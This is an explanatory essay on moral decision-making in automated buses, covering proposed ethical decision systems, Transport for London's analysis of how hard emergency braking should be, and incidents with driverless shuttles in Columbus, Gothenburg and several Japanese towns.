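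Most work on vehicle ethics concerns people on the road, but moral problems also arise inside a bus. For example, a passenger may collapse while others have a train to catch. In *Ethical Requirements for Transport Systems with Automated Buses*, Epting argues that some vulnerable passengers depend on the driver for care as well as transport, so operators should not fully automate every bus.

*Ethical Decision-making for the Inside of Autonomous Buses Moral Dilemmas* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage system for moral dilemmas inside an automated bus. It starts from the difficulty that ethical values have no common unit for comparing, say, delay and injury.

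The first stage gathers people's moral values and uses a generative adversarial network to build a wide range of scenarios from them. This type of network consists of two neural networks that train against each other: one produces artificial examples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the artificial examples become steadily more convincing. The system can then train on many more situations than people could judge one by one, but it may learn from a scenario that no person has ever considered. Generative adversarial networks also tend to produce many variations on common examples and few rare ones, which could leave out cases such as a wheelchair user on a crowded bus.

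The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning called thresholded lexicographic deep Q-learning. In Q-learning, software estimates a value Q for each action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then continues well. In the deep version, a neural network makes the estimate. With several objectives, each action has several values, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. "Lexicographic" means ranking the objectives in order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. A threshold, C, sets how much of an objective is enough. With three objectives, the usual procedure is:

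1. Keep the actions for which Q₁ ≥ C₁.
2. Of those, keep the actions for which Q₂ ≥ C₂.
3. Of those, choose the action with the highest Q₃.

If no action reaches a minimum, the software keeps whichever comes closest.

In this invented example, a passenger on a bus has collapsed. The first objective is to get the passenger to medical care in time, the second is to avoid injuring anyone else, and the third is to keep delay short.

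| Option | Chance that care comes in time | Chance that nobody else falls | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast back streets to the hospital | 98% | 90% | 12 min |
| Main road to the hospital | 95% | 99% | 15 min |
| Meet an ambulance two stops ahead | 91% | 99% | 4 min |
| Finish the route | 70% | 99% | 0 min |

With minimums of 90% for timely care and 98% for avoiding falls, the first step rules out finishing the route and the second rules out the back streets. The bus then meets the ambulance because that causes less delay than taking the main road. A strict ranking with no minimums would send the bus through the back streets, which slightly improves the chance of timely care but carries a one-in-ten chance that someone falls.

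The thresholds matter as much as the order. If the first minimum rises to 95%, the bus takes the main road. At 96%, only the back streets qualify, so raising the minimum by one percentage point makes a fall ten times as likely. With thresholds, the designer doesn't have to set a single exchange rate between care and falls. But the trade-off they create is odd, because no reduction in falls can make up for any loss of care below the minimum, and extra care above it counts for nothing.

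Huang and colleagues tested their system in a case study of bus route planning, against other methods for handling several objectives at once. They compared how well each method found the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Their system found more of these policies, spread more evenly across the possible compromises. Its coverage rate, which in this kind of research usually means the share of the best available compromises that a method finds, was 27% higher than that of the benchmarks. It also did better than systems without ethical objectives on average reward, cost and how reliably training settled on a policy. In user studies, people found the system accurate and usable.

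These results concern search and learning. A method that finds more compromises gives an operator a better set of options, but somebody still has to choose among them. A 27% gain in coverage does not mean 27% fewer injuries, and planning a route allows far more time to make a decision than an emergency stop does.

### Judges who disagree

GenEth relies on the judgement of ethicists, while the bus system draws on values collected from people and checks its results with users. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of the field, similarly contrasts GenEth's expert review with the crowd judgements of the Moral Machine. Ethicists can name the feature that makes two cases different, but five ethicists can hardly represent all bus riders.

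Ethicists pick GenEth's cases by hand, so a small set may reflect only the situations they happened to think of. The bus system's generator covers more situations, but makes it harder to trace where each case came from.

When ethicists using GenEth disagree, the Andersons want them to find out whether they see different features, score them differently or weigh them differently, and to keep machines out of the decision if they still cannot agree. The bus system can leave conflicting aims as separate objectives. A dispute over whether care matters more than preventing falls then becomes one over the order of the objectives and their minimums, which operators could at least conduct in public.

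A passenger could challenge GenEth by pointing to a clause and supplying a counterexample, like the swerving driver. In the bus system, the same passenger could question the order of objectives or a threshold, but a neural network produces the estimates that are compared with that threshold. If the network estimated the ambulance's chance of arriving in time at 89% instead of 91%, the bus in the example would drive to the hospital, and nobody could find the mistake by reading the rule.

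More recent work moves further from readable rules. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes to train a vehicle's ethical choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is also used to train chatbots. People compare possible responses, and the system learns to produce those they prefer. The method has a utilitarian version, which aims for the fewest casualties, and a Kantian one, which forbids using a person merely as a tool. Choosing a version therefore settles a large part of the question before any judge sees a case. The usual form of this training also handles disagreement badly. If 60% of judges want the vehicle to brake and 40% do not, the system learns a slightly higher score for braking, and a vehicle that always takes the highest-scoring action will brake every time.

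### Settling cases by discussion

Judges can also discuss the cases with one another before anyone derives a rule. Saarinen (2024), in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, tried this with five people. Each first answered five crash dilemmas alone and explained the answers in an interview. The five then met online for 72 minutes under the rules of discourse ethics, which require participants to be sincere and open-minded and to give reasons that others could accept. If they could not all agree, the majority's decision stood unless someone found a better one.

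Before the meeting, the five were not unanimous on any dilemma. Afterwards they all agreed on three: a car should protect an innocent pedestrian over its own passenger, it should do so even if it carries three passengers, and it should not sacrifice its passenger to save three people who are crossing illegally. They were still divided on whether a car should hit three people ahead or swerve into one bystander, with three of the five voting against swerving.

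Saarinen turned these answers into a policy of confining harm to the vehicle's users by default, or to whoever created the danger by breaking the law. The vehicle follows fixed rules so that others can predict what it will do. This policy would be harsh for a bus, where it could mean sacrificing twenty passengers for one pedestrian. It also conflicts with the strong preference Bigman and Gray found, in much bigger samples, for saving the larger group.

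In their interviews, three of the five participants said they would steer away from a child and into an elderly person. Yet the thesis reports fierce opposition to choosing by age. Saarinen suggests that people may keep such preferences only when they don't have to defend them. Another possible explanation is that people keep these preferences but hide them from others. One participant thought most people would hit the elderly person but that "saying it out loud is quite difficult". The thesis cannot establish which explanation is right because it had only five participants, chosen partly for their ability to argue.

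A British project applied the method to buses. For *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues analysed 1,502 survey responses, mostly from people they reached through Facebook, and held two workshops with 15 people in total. They doubt that software can learn ethics from examples alone, because crashes are rare, new situations keep arising, and a system trained this way cannot explain why an action was right. GenEth's clauses partly address the last objection. The researchers propose that communities state their values explicitly so that engineers can write them into the software as mathematical goals.

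Survey respondents rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). They gave an average of 7.0 to the statement that a bus should take emergency action to protect a pedestrian who steps out, even if this risks injuring passengers. They gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that a bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, and a quarter of them chose the midpoint. They mostly opposed crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist but supported it to avoid hitting someone. Workshop participants were stricter about traffic law.

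Workshop participants also considered a crowded bus that brakes suddenly at 30 mph to avoid seriously injuring an elderly pedestrian, throwing its standing passengers off balance. Some would accept an injury on board to protect the pedestrian, who was likely to be hurt more badly. Others thought a person's vulnerability should not change how the bus behaves. When the facilitators replaced the pedestrian with a dog, some still wanted the bus to brake hard, while others put the passengers first. The facilitators then added a moped following too closely behind, and one participant preferred to endanger its rider rather than the dog because the rider was breaking the law.

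Reed and colleagues drew several "ethical red lines" from these discussions, including that a bus must not take risks to save time or money and that it should protect all road users equally. The rule about saving time is clear enough to test, but equal protection is much less clear. It could mean giving everyone's injuries equal weight or giving everyone an equal share of the risk, and these can require different amounts of braking when the bus is crowded. Some participants wanted operators to fit plenty of handrails, which would reduce injuries under either reading.

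## London's calculation of how hard a bus should brake

Participants in the British workshops had to say whether a bus should brake hard for a pedestrian, but they didn't know how many passengers a hard stop injures. Transport for London (TfL), which is responsible for the city's buses, commissioned the research company TRL to estimate this. Knight, Dodd and colleagues (2022) describe the first calculation, which they finished in 2018, in *The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard*. Dodd, Knight and colleagues (2022) repeated it with far more data in *Bus Safety Standard* and reached a different answer.

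Both calculations concern advanced emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. AEB is a driver-assistance system, and Transport for London tells manufacturers that it should act only in the last second or two and that the driver remains responsible throughout. The same choice about how hard to brake arises in a driverless bus, where no driver shares the decision.

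*TfL Bus Safety Programme* (Smith, Pallikarides and colleagues, 2026) compiles police figures for London's buses from 2016 to 2024 that show why the choice is difficult.

| | Killed | Seriously injured | Slightly injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians hit by buses | 47 | 539 | 1,279 |
| Bus passengers | 11 | 739 | 8,009 |

Pedestrians die more often, but far more passengers get hurt, many of them in falls when the bus hits nothing at all.

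### Three settings for the brakes

The researchers compared a system that can brake at up to 9 m/s², about the limit for a modern bus, with versions capped at 7 and 5 m/s². All three start braking at the same moment, and none can brake harder than a driver who pushes the pedal to the floor.

An invented case shows what a cap costs the pedestrian. A bus is travelling at 40 km/h when its brakes take hold 6 metres from a woman crossing the road. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up, its speed when it reaches her is:

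impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

Here v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance. The bus hits her at about 14 km/h with full braking, 23 km/h with the 7 m/s² cap and 29 km/h with the 5 m/s² cap.

Such short distances are typical. In an earlier study of 48 deaths involving London buses, 37 of the dead were pedestrians, 30 of whom were crossing in front of a bus moving at normal speed. In about two-thirds of cases, the pedestrian became a recognisable danger less than a second before impact. Drivers usually need 0.75 to 1.5 seconds to react.

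The argument for a cap depends mainly on false positives, such as braking for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and straight back. In 2020 a passenger on a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, fell when it stopped suddenly. Knight and colleagues count braking as a false positive if most careful, competent and alert drivers would not have braked. They put braking slightly too early for a real danger in a separate category, because some braking was needed anyway.

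### What makes passengers fall

Laboratory research suggests that even gentle braking can unbalance standing passengers. In 1997, De Graaf and Van Weperen stood 22 people on a moving belt with their feet together and nothing to hold. The highest acceleration at which they could keep their balance averaged 0.45 to 0.6 m/s², depending on which way they faced. In a 2021 experiment by Krasna and colleagues, more than half of 24 volunteers had to take at least one step at 1 m/s². Krasna's team recommended that buses brake at no more than 1 m/s² in normal service, less than half the EU's 2.4 m/s² limit for automated vehicles with standing passengers.

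London's drivers brake far harder than these limits. Dodd and colleagues later measured buses exceeding 3 m/s² about once every 15 km. Knight and colleagues estimated that the fleet slowed at between 1 and 2 m/s² about 2.4 billion times a year, and that this injured only about 60 people. The laboratory thresholds show when an unsupported person has to move to stay upright, but most bus passengers are sitting or holding something, and a stumble seldom injures anyone.

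How quickly the braking builds up, known as jerk, may matter too. De Graaf and Van Weperen tested another ten people at an acceleration of 1 m/s². When the acceleration built up slowly, at 1 m/s³, 65% kept their balance, compared with 2.5% at 10 m/s³. People need about a second to take a steadying step, so braking more gradually would give them more time.

Braking that builds up more gradually would protect the pedestrian less. In one emergency stop that Dodd and colleagues recorded, deceleration rose by about 7.5 m/s² in half a second. Limiting jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 6 m/s³, a level common in laboratory tests, would stretch that rise to 1.25 seconds. At 40 km/h, the bus would need almost 4 metres more to stop.

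CCTV from buses gives a better idea of who gets hurt. Dodd and colleagues analysed 238 new incidents in which a bus braked and somebody on board fell or was thrown against something. Braking injured 13.4% of the standing passengers and 2.8% of those sitting normally. But 78 of the 142 injured passengers had been sitting normally, because most people on board had seats. The percentages cover only incidents in which somebody fell or was thrown, so they greatly overstate the danger of an ordinary stop. In many of the videos, the researchers could not see why one or two people fell while ten or twenty others did not.

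### How the model works

The model estimates how many casualties AEB would prevent each year if every London bus had it:

net casualties prevented = casualties avoided in collisions − extra passenger injuries in real emergencies − (false positives × injuries per false positive)

For the first term, Knight and colleagues went through past collisions one by one and judged what AEB would have changed. The table covers 21 pedestrian deaths of a kind AEB might prevent, and its numbers are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

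| Maximum braking | Collisions avoided | Deaths reduced to serious injuries | Total deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 m/s² | 6–8 | 4–6 | 12 |
| 5 m/s² | 2–5 | 6–9 | 11 |

The cap greatly affects whether the bus hits the pedestrian but has little effect on the number of deaths in the model. The researchers assumed that any useful reduction in speed lowered the injury by exactly one grade, from fatal to serious or from serious to slight. London had about four deaths of this kind a year, so the settings would prevent roughly 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 of them. The difference between each estimate and the next comes from a single reconstructed case.

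The researchers also expected AEB to injure more passengers in real emergencies, because it would brake harder than drivers do. Drivers in the recorded pedestrian collisions braked at 2.9 m/s² on average, and the researchers estimated that AEB would brake at between 3.0 and 5.5 m/s². They expected this to raise the share of passengers injured from 0.7% to between 1.0% and 1.8%. With full braking, that meant 6 to 27 more slight injuries a year across the fleet. However, passengers would benefit when AEB prevented their bus from hitting a car or another bus.

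Nobody knew how often false positives would occur on a London bus, so the researchers assumed one every 600,000 to 1 million km. The fleet drives 490 million km a year, so it would have between 490 and 817 false positives annually.

The number of injuries in each false positive is the most delicate part. The researchers calculated it from ordinary driving:

injuries per braking event = yearly injuries at a given deceleration / yearly braking events at that deceleration

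Operators recorded an average of 974 injuries a year from braking without a collision. In the first set of CCTV cases, 42% of injuries happened when braking reached 6 to 7 m/s², which gives about 409 a year. The researchers estimated that London's buses braked that hard 3,419 times a year, so each event injured 0.12 people on average. At 8 to 9 m/s², they estimated 25 events a year, with an average of 1.26 injuries each. At 4 to 5 m/s², only one event in 15,000 hurt anyone. On these figures, full braking for a false positive was very dangerous, but capping the braking at 5 m/s² made it almost harmless.

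But the researchers had extrapolated those 25 hard stops from 400 km of driving in one instrumented bus, with no passengers and with drivers who knew they were being recorded. The bus never braked harder than 3.5 m/s², so they estimated the number of harder stops by extending a trend line.

Knight and colleagues' estimate of injuries from false positives with full braking depended heavily on how they handled the data. Their main estimate was that up to 363 people a year would be injured. When they left out moments when the driver had only lifted off the accelerator, the trend changed and the figure fell to 74. When they instead smoothed the injury data from CCTV, it rose to 1,393. The estimates for systems with capped braking changed much less.

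### A million kilometres of braking

For the new study, Dodd and colleagues fitted recording equipment to 50 buses in passenger service. By the end of August 2021, the buses had covered more than 1.1 million km and slowed down over 12 million times. The distances in the middle column are calculated from the earlier estimates.

| Peak deceleration | Distance between events, 2018 estimate | Distance between events, 2021 measurement |
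|---|---|---|
| 5–6 m/s² | 12,200 km | 2,810 km |
| 6–7 m/s² | 143,000 km | 13,740 km |
| 7–8 m/s² | 1.7 million km | 19,097 km |
| 8–9 m/s² | 19 million km | 31,298 km |

Hard stops were far more common than previously thought, but the number of injured passengers had not changed. With the same injuries divided among many more stops, the estimated danger of each stop, and so of each false positive, was much lower.

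Dodd and colleagues misstate the size of this change in one passage. They put the distance between the hardest stops at 19 million km in the old estimate and 40,000 km in the new data. They then convert the second figure into 475 stops a year and call this an almost twenty-fold increase. But 19 million divided by 40,000 is 475, so the increase is 475-fold. One stop every 40,000 km would mean about 12,000 stops a year. With the 31,298 km reported in their results, the increase is about 600-fold. The mistake understates the change, so correcting it does not weaken their conclusion.

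Many of the hard stops could not have hurt a passenger because the bus was carrying none. The researchers watched video of 60 stops above 5 m/s² and found passengers on only ten of the buses. Some drivers were testing their brakes outside the depot. The researchers reduced the number of hard stops to account for this, but the hardest ones were still about 100 times as frequent as in the old estimate.

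They also combined the 238 new CCTV incidents with 63 old ones, which changed the results much less than the braking data did. The table shows the casualties prevented each year under the old and new inputs. A negative number means AEB would cause more casualties than it prevented.

| Maximum braking | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | −69.4 to 41.3 | 101.6 to 142.4 |
| 7 m/s² | 67.0 to 110.7 | 89.9 to 123.2 |
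| 5 m/s² | 57.0 to 117.4 | 55.2 to 116.5 |

Full braking went from worst to best, while the result for the 5 m/s² cap hardly moved. (The old figures come from a rebuilt model. Knight and colleagues had originally put full braking at between 241 extra casualties and 153 fewer, and Dodd and colleagues traced the difference to a minor error.)

Dodd and colleagues call their evidence "very robust". That is fair for how often buses brake hard, but less so for how often they do it with passengers on board, because the correction for empty buses depends on ten stops out of 60. Given random variation alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 28%. The recordings were also made when the pandemic had left buses unusually empty, whereas the yearly injury figures predate the pandemic.

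A second data set partly addresses this worry. Greenroad, a company that monitors drivers, supplied records covering almost 1 billion km between 2009 and 2020. Above 5 m/s², the rate of hard braking in these records closely matched the rate in the new data after the correction for empty buses. However, Greenroad's figures appear to include empty buses. If so, hard stops with passengers on board were rarer than assumed in the model, and each false positive would be more dangerous.

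London's future fleet may also brake differently. The five electric buses in the trial never braked harder than 7 m/s², but in Greenroad's records electric buses braked hard more often than other buses. Dodd and colleagues could not tell which pattern would hold as electric buses spread to more routes.

The model assumes that all three systems start braking at the same moment, which favours full braking. A manufacturer that caps the force has a reason to brake earlier, which would recover some of the lost protection but cause more false positives, though each would be milder. Mercedes had already begun to sell a city bus whose AEB brakes only partially. Because the model varies only the strength of braking, it doesn't compare the best systems that engineers could design around each strength.

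### Passengers lose a little and pedestrians gain more

At a TfL workshop, someone raised the concern that AEB might protect younger, fitter pedestrians at the expense of older or disabled passengers. Dodd and colleagues therefore worked out who would gain and lose, citing the 2020 recommendations to the European Commission on reducing harm and inequality between road users.

Pedestrians gain the most by far. Bus passengers lose slightly as a group, even if the system never makes a mistake, because harder braking in real emergencies injures a few more of them than it saves from injury in collisions. False positives add to the loss. If braking is capped at 5 m/s², the number of false positives barely affects passengers' risk, but the small loss in real emergencies remains.

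Women made up 74% of the adult and elderly passengers injured in the CCTV cases, while men made up about half of the pedestrians injured in collisions with buses. The researchers divided the gains and losses by age and sex, then added up each group's results as passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants. Every group gained overall when false positives were rare. Older women began to lose more than they gained at one false positive every 200,000 km. For girls under 16, this happened at one every 80,000 to 100,000 km when the results were measured in money.

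Dodd and colleagues suggested a minimum of 300,000 km between false positives for anyone who wants to avoid making any of these groups worse off. This would allow about 1,600 false positives a year across the fleet, or four to five a day.

This resembles the German ethics commission's condition that programming to reduce casualties should lower everyone's risk. London's analysis uses age and sex only to check a policy's effects, so it does not conflict with the German ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics. But it tests only groups, so an older woman who takes the bus every day and seldom crosses a busy road could be worse off even if older women as a whole are safer. Her loss is probably small, because nearly every bus passenger is also a pedestrian at both ends of the trip. The researchers had no figures for disabled people, whose risk of falling was part of the original concern.

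Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would accept this transfer, since the pedestrian may die and most injured passengers have minor injuries. Someone who puts more weight on who created the danger might reject it, because many pedestrians in the fatal cases had stepped out unexpectedly or without looking, while the passengers had done nothing to cause the danger.

### Deaths, injuries and money

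To compare deaths with injuries, the researchers used the Department for Transport's standard values for preventing casualties. Dividing the researchers' money totals by their casualty totals gives about £1.8 million for a death, £207,000 for a serious injury and £16,000 for a slight one. One death therefore counts as much as roughly 115 slight injuries.

| Data | Maximum braking | Deaths prevented | Serious injuries prevented | Slight injuries prevented | Yearly value |
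|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9 m/s² | 2.2–2.3 | 17.9–23.5 | −89.4 to 15.5 | £6.2m–£9.3m |
| Old | 7 m/s² | 2.2 | 27.0–28.6 | 37.8–79.9 | £10.2m–£11.2m |
| Old | 5 m/s² | 2.0 | 28.9–29.5 | 26.1–85.9 | £10.1m–£11.2m |
| New | 9 m/s² | 2.4 | 30.4–31.0 | 68.9–109.0 | £11.8m–£12.6m |
| New | 7 m/s² | 2.2 | 28.7–29.7 | 59.0–91.3 | £10.9m–£11.6m |
| New | 5 m/s² | 2.0 | 28.9–29.5 | 24.3–85.0 | £10.1m–£11.1m |

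With the old data, the best level of braking depended on the measure used. Full braking might have injured 69 more people a year than having no AEB, yet it showed a benefit of £6.2 million because the deaths and serious injuries it prevented were valued much more highly than the slight injuries it caused. The capped systems showed a larger financial benefit. Full braking came out best only when deaths alone were counted, and then by very little.

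At the midpoints of the ranges in the old figures, full braking prevented about 0.25 more deaths a year than the 5 m/s² cap, but it prevented 8.5 fewer serious injuries and 93 fewer slight ones. At the standard values, preventing those injuries was worth about £3.2 million. Full braking would have ranked above the cap only if preventing a death was worth roughly £13 million, seven times the official figure.

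With the new data, full braking prevents more deaths, serious injuries and slight injuries at the midpoints than either cap, so it now ranks first whatever value each is given. The belief that injuring a passenger is worse than failing to save a pedestrian from the same injury could still justify a cap. The money totals cannot reflect this distinction, because the model gives every slight injury the same monetary value, whether the bus caused it by throwing someone to the floor or failed to prevent it.

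Knight and colleagues also compared these benefits with the cost of the equipment, which manufacturers and other firms put at £2,000 to £4,000 a bus. Over twelve years, full braking returned between 23p and £7.36 for each pound spent, and the 5 m/s² cap returned between £1.89 and £5.77. An authority that wanted to be sure of getting its money back would have chosen a cap. Dodd and colleagues did not repeat this comparison.

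### What London adopted

TfL has required AEB on new buses entering the fleet since 2024. According to the National Road Safety Conference's *Bus Safety Standard*, London was the first city to require it. The system must score above zero in TfL's track tests, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that false positives will be rare enough. In early 2022, the provisional limit was one false positive every 600,000 km.

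A score above zero is a low standard. Dodd and colleagues explain that a system could reach it by slowing the bus a little in the easiest test, being switched on by default and not braking in a mock-up of a bus stop. TfL had set the standard low because nobody knew whether a cap on braking would be better, and it let manufacturers decide whether to use one. The new results favoured full braking, but the rule did not require it.

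Dodd and colleagues offered TfL several ways to change this. It could demand better performance in real emergencies, halve the distance required between false positives to 300,000 km, or set that distance on a sliding scale, from 300,000 km for systems that brake at less than 5 m/s² to 700,000 km for those that reach 8 m/s² or more. The researchers warned that relaxing the limit on false positives without raising the performance standard could fill the market with cheap systems that hardly protected anyone. They also suggested accepting evidence from other cities with similarly dense and complex traffic, since a manufacturer may not want to repeat such long drives for each new customer.

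International rules gave manufacturers little guidance. UN Regulation 131 sets emergency braking requirements for heavy vehicles, but when Dodd and colleagues reported in February 2022, it exempted buses designed for standing passengers. The vehicles it did cover had to respond only to other vehicles ahead, not to pedestrians. A UN working group was preparing requirements for detecting pedestrians, but the researchers did not expect these to apply to city buses either.

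London's results cannot yet confirm the prediction. In April 2026, Smith and colleagues evaluated TfL's Bus Safety Standard, the package of measures that includes AEB. They assessed cameras that replace mirrors, speed assistance and artificial vehicle sounds separately, but not AEB. Their data ended in March 2024, only three months into the year in which AEB became compulsory on new buses.

Smith and colleagues also assessed the package as a whole. Between 2016/17 and 2023/24, casualties fell by 40.8% on routes where at least some buses had the new equipment and by 21.5% on other routes. Transport for London's *TfL unveils next-generation Bus Safety Standard to make London buses safer* (2026) cites this comparison as evidence for the package. The gap was much smaller when Smith and colleagues compared three-year periods, which give larger samples: casualties fell by 29.3% on routes with the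 new equipment and by 24.6% on the others. Deaths and serious injuries rose on both sets of routes, though by less on those with the new equipment. Almost none of the difference between the two sets of routes can be due to emergency braking.

In June 2026 TfL announced that it would extend AEB to turning buses in the next phase of the standard, which covers buses entering service up to 2033. The current specification requires buses to record each AEB activation with their CCTV, so investigators can see whether the danger was real. Knight and colleagues had proposed a more direct test, which was to fit AEB to half the buses on several routes and count the false positives and injuries in each half.

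## Driverless buses in service: Columbus, Gothenburg and Yahiko

Automated buses are still too rare for a calculation like London's, so most of the evidence on how they behave in traffic comes from single incidents. Many of these involve the same decision rule, which is to stop when there is doubt about an object ahead or the vehicle's own condition. The rule protects people in front of the bus, but it can injure passengers and surprise drivers behind. Someone also has to get the bus moving again.

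### Columbus: a fall at 7 mph

In early February 2020, Columbus, Ohio, launched a free shuttle service in its Linden neighbourhood with two small electric vehicles from the French company EasyMile. According to Smart Cities Dive (2020), the shuttles linked places such as a recreation centre, a transit centre and services for older people. An operator with access to the controls rode on each.

On 20 February, a shuttle with two passengers was pulling away from a stop at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it braked suddenly, and a 44-year-old woman fell from her seat. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, then barred 16 EasyMile shuttles from carrying passengers. Reuters reporter Shepardson wrote that they were in ten states, while Smart Cities Dive reported ten cities. The shuttles could still use public roads while empty, and EasyMile called this "a clear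 indication" that the regulator considered them safe for other road users. That is a fair reading, since the people most at risk from this kind of stop were those on board.

Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which triggered an internal safety mechanism that applied the brakes. EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that subway trains and trams brake more abruptly.

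Stopping was reasonable, since a vehicle that isn't going where its software expects might end up on the pavement. But that doesn't explain why the shuttle had to brake so hard. From 7.1 mph, a vehicle stops in about 1 metre when braking at 5 m/s², and in about 2.1 metres at 2.4 m/s², the EU's usual limit for unbelted passengers. Harder braking shortens the stop by about a metre, which helps only someone standing right in front of the bus.

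EasyMile had already had a similar case in Utah in July 2019, when a 76-year-old man needed medical help after one of its shuttles stopped abruptly for an obstacle. The company said the shuttle had stopped "as it is programmed to do". The operators lowered the top speed, and EasyMile put up signs warning of sudden stops. The Columbus shuttle was moving so slowly that a lower speed limit would hardly have helped.

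In May 2020, the regulator set out the conditions for the shuttles to carry passengers again. EasyMile had to fit seat belts, add signs and audio warnings about sudden stops, and train its operators to remind passengers to hold on. Smart Columbus was working on adjustments that would "reduce – but not entirely prevent" such stops. The city had already asked other drivers to keep their distance from the shuttles.

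Most of these measures prepare people for the rule without changing it. Seat belts are the most useful, because a belted passenger can sit through a hard stop unharmed. They suit small shuttles where everyone has a seat, but using them on a crowded city bus would mean no longer letting passengers stand.

### Gothenburg: the traffic behind

The bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, was an e-ATAK, a larger Level 4 model from the Turkish manufacturer Karsan. It had been running in the city centre since late March 2026 but first carried passengers on 25 May, with a safety driver on board. About an hour into that service, it braked and a tram hit it from behind.

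The collision injured nobody. A spokesperson for Västtrafik, the public transport operator, said it caused no material damage either, according to Politis' *Driverless Bus Collides With Tram in Sweden on First Day Carrying Passengers*. But Karsan, which made the bus, said that it "sustained damage", in a statement quoted in Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. Karsan had little reason to invent damage to its own bus, so there was probably some, perhaps too slight to notice at first.

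Karsan's preliminary finding was that the automated system had "functioned as designed" and that the tram had followed too closely. Västtrafik took the bus out of service for inspection and said the circumstances were still under investigation. It is unclear what the investigation found or whether the bus has carried passengers since. The Swedish transport agency's permit for the trial runs until 31 July 2027.

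Neither Karsan nor Västtrafik explained what the bus had braked for, so nobody can judge whether it protected someone or reacted to a false positive. Karsan's statement doesn't resolve this, because a bus can work as designed and still stop where the driver behind sees no reason for it.

An invented example shows how much room such a stop requires. A tram follows a bus at 30 km/h and can't steer round it. The tram driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², so the tram needs about 22 metres to stop. If the bus brakes at 2.4 m/s², it travels 14 metres before stopping, and the tram needs a gap of at least 8 metres. If the bus brakes at 5 m/s², the tram needs 15 metres. A tram driver who leaves 10 metres would therefore avoid the bus in the first case but hit it in the second.

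A very similar collision had happened in Kumamoto, Japan, on 30 January 2025, where the reason for the stop is known. An automated bus on a test run was turning left at a junction when it detected a pedestrian partly off the pavement. It slowed and stopped, and an ordinary bus ran into it. The city reported in *自動運転バスの事故発生について（第１報）* (2025) that the collision broke the automated bus's rear window and the ordinary bus's mirror. Nobody was injured, including the about 20 people on the ordinary bus.

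A month later, the city published its response in *自動運転バスの事故状況及び今後の対応について* (2025). It found nothing wrong with the automated system and kept the rule because pedestrians would keep stepping off the pavement there. But it added an exception under which the person on board would take the wheel and steer past when necessary to keep the vehicles behind moving.

Official statistics can hide crashes that this rule contributes to. In *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), Japan's transport ministry counts one accident or incident related to automated driving functions in its trials in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It lists 14 cases in 2024 as unrelated to those functions, including four vehicle faults, and it puts being hit while stationary in this category. That classification makes sense if the bus was waiting at a red light, but if the bus had just stopped for something a human driver would have passed,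 the automated system contributed to the crash.

In April 2026, the Hokuriku-Shin'etsu Transport Bureau (2026), a regional regulator in Japan, reviewed seven accidents that injured people inside ordinary human-driven buses in 2025. It told operators to avoid sudden starts, acceleration and braking, and to allow for passengers who move about or lose their balance. An automated bus that stops hard whenever it is unsure can't meet that standard. It would need a higher confidence threshold for hard braking than for gentle braking.

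Steering away instead of stopping carries its own risk. On 9 November 2026, an automated bus in the Japanese hot-spring resort of Kinosaki Onsen detected a large oncoming lorry, steered left to avoid it and scraped a stone wall. This was the bus's first day of public service, according to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*. None of the eight people on board was hurt. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japanischer Thermalbadort muss nach Unfall Testbetrieb mit selbstfahrendem Bus auf unbestimmte Zeit aussetzen* that more than three weeks later, it was still unclear when the service would resume.

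### Yahiko: after the bus had stopped

Yahiko, a village in Niigata Prefecture, Japan, turned to automation because it was short of drivers. The local bus company had pulled out, and the drivers of the replacement service were ageing and hard to find, so the village could not extend its routes. The village gave this explanation in *新潟県弥彦村で自動運転 EV「MiCa」の通年運行を開始* (2024), written with its partners Dai Nippon Printing and BOLDLY, which also ran the Kumamoto test. Year-round service began in February 2024 with the MiCa, a small Estonian-made shuttle.

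Niigata Prefecture describes the service as Level 2, meaning the system steers and brakes while a person on board supervises it and takes over when necessary. A contractor supplied the onboard supervisors, and another person monitored the shuttles from an office in the village. The long-term aim was Level 4.

On 12 April 2026, a shuttle in Yahiko struck a man in his 40s and a woman in her 30s from behind. Both were injured but conscious. The fullest account is Particle.news' *Yahiko Suspends Autonomous Shuttle After Crash That Injured Two*, an automated summary of what village officials told reporters the next day. The officials said that the shuttle detected pedestrians and stopped about 55 metres short of the collision site, and that the operator then switched to manual control to steer past them. The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians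 in April 2026*, a register entry based on Japanese press reports, adds that the shuttle mounted the pavement.

If that account is right, the automated system kept the pedestrians safe, and the shuttle injured them after the operator took over to get it moving again. The shuttle was stationary and the operator chose when to take over, whereas worries about handover usually concern an inattentive driver who has a second or two to react. Even at 20 km/h, the shuttle would have taken about ten seconds to cover 55 metres.

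The manoeuvre was not unusual. Yahiko's operators had to take over whenever the shuttle needed to pass an obstacle, much as Kumamoto had decided its own operators should. A rule that makes the bus stop often therefore also makes operators take the controls often, close to the pedestrians it stopped for. A fair assessment of the rule has to count the injuries that result from these takeovers.

### Who answers when a person takes over

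The village halted the service, the mayor apologised, and officials said the operator had probably made an error. Investigators had not yet confirmed whether the operator had braked before the impact.

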